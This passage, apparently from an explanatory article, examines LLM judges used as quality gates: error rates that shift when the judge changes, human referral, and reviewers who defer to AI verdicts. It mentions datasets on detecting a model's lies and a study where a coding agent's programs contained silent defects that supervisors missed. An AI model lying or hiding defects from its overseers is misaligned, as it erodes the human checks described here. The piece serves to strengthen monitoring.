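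The correction's main advantage is that old labels stay useful when the share of right drafts changes, provided that *T* and *F* stay the same. In Fiedler's biology test, they didn't. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded the true difference.

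Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the margin then ranged from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that relies more on the human labels when the judge is weak correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting *T*, *F* and their difference with margins of error, and making a weaker claim when the difference is small.

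### When a measurement expires

*T* and *F* describe one judge with one prompt on one source of drafts. Changing the judge model can make a strict gate lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that switching models could move the proportion of errors that were false passes by up to 56 percentage points while accuracy changed little, so checking accuracy may not reveal the change.

A newer or larger model isn't reliably a better judge either. The July 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues, which also found that repeated votes add little, compared successive releases of MiniMax's models. No upgrade changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Among the Qwen3 models, moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on misleading answer pairs from 46% to 62%. But on a broader set of comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 77%, one percentage point below the smallest.

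The software around the judge also affects the measurement. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer and kept no record of how often this happened. In the Singapore study, about a tenth of outputs lacked a usable label. If a tenth of verdicts were unreadable and the gate passed all those drafts, an *F* of 5% would rise to 14.5%. Developers should send such drafts back to the judge or to a person, and keep the judge's raw replies.

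Remeasuring after changing the judge or its prompt takes little work, because the new version can be run on drafts that experts have already labelled. But a new drafting model makes new mistakes, so experts need to label its drafts too.

The held-out set also becomes less reliable as it is reused to choose between prompts. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 60 wrong drafts, and each prompt has a true *F* of 5%. Each has less than a 5% chance of a clean result, but if the results were independent, there would be a 61% chance of at least one clean result. The developer would then naturally pick a prompt whose clean result was luck. Results from similar prompts overlap, which reduces the effect, but the chosen prompt still needs a final test on fresh drafts.

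### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can send doubtful drafts to a person instead of passing or failing them. Several methods set a confidence cut-off so that the judge's remaining verdicts meet a stated error limit. The developer collects the judge's confidence scores on labelled examples, calculates the error rate above each possible cut-off, and chooses a cut-off whose error rate is below the limit, with a margin for chance. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for judges that choose between two answers.

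In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is uncertain about an answer to a factual question first looks up evidence and judges again. It flags the answer for human review only if it is still uncertain. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the judge first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people would prefer. It picks an answer from the shortlist only if a further statistical test supports the choice.

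These guarantees are useful, but they hold only on average and for new drafts that resemble the labelled ones, and they concern agreement with the people who labelled them. They also don't necessarily limit *F*, so a gate needs a limit on wrong passes specifically. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts are right and the judge makes 50 errors, all false passes. The judge meets a 5% limit on wrong verdicts but passes half of the 100 wrong drafts.

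Referral also depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. Calibration doesn't ensure this. A judge that reports 90% confidence in every verdict, and is right 90% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but a person can't use its scores to choose which verdicts to check. Many judges aren't calibrated, including the critics in the economics benchmark CRED.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested referral on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, covering tasks such as checking facts, recognising a model's lies and spotting unsafe plans. The most common answer from three paid online raters scored 62.5%, and Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%. The raters and Claude often erred on different questions, so always knowing which to trust would have raised the score to 78.0%.

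Simple rules based on confidence captured almost none of that potential. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing, even the rule that turned out best for each combination scored 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model on average. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Adjusting the confidence scores improved their overall calibration but didn't necessarily make them better at picking out errors.

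If people review only the drafts the model is unsure about, they never see the ones it passes confidently but wrongly. The simplest protection is to also send them a random sample of passed drafts, which keeps the estimate of precision up to date.

### What a reviewer does with a pass

A person who checks a draft after the judge may catch fewer errors than one who works alone. The same study, led by Sampura Research, also tested raters who had AI help. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

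| Help | Right when the model was wrong | Change when the model was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Gemini's partial answers | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

With Sonnet's help, people corrected a little over half as many of Sonnet's errors as they did alone. Overall accuracy hardly moved, so a company that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change. Listing alternatives didn't solve the problem. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Help also made people worse at recognising unsafe plans for an agent. Their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and to 84.9% with Gemini.

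Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the fall. The raters were online workers, and specialists might be better at resisting bad suggestions. None of the raters saw a pass verdict. A reviewer who sees a bare "pass" has no argument to be persuaded by but is told outright that someone has already checked the draft, so the effect could be smaller or larger than in these studies.

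Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a human reviewer as an independent second check. If a judge passes 100 wrong drafts, reviewers at the study's unaided rate would correct about 37. If seeing the pass affected them as much as Sonnet's suggestions did, they would correct about 21. Both figures may be too high, because drafts that a judge wrongly passes are probably harder than average.

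Reviewers may not notice that they have missed something. In the *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) experiment, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced programs with silent defects. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not expose it, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Developers can hide the verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this approach, and cite earlier work on fact-checking in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its conclusion. For a research brief, the reviewer would see the passage behind each claim but not the judge's "pass".

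Reviewers also need to learn when the judge has been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback were less easily persuaded by an assistant's false claims than by true ones, but they later trusted that assistant as much as others trusted a helpful one. The researchers suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they doubt the adviser as well as the claim. A team could provide that confirmation by mixing a few drafts with known errors into the review queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones the judge had passed.
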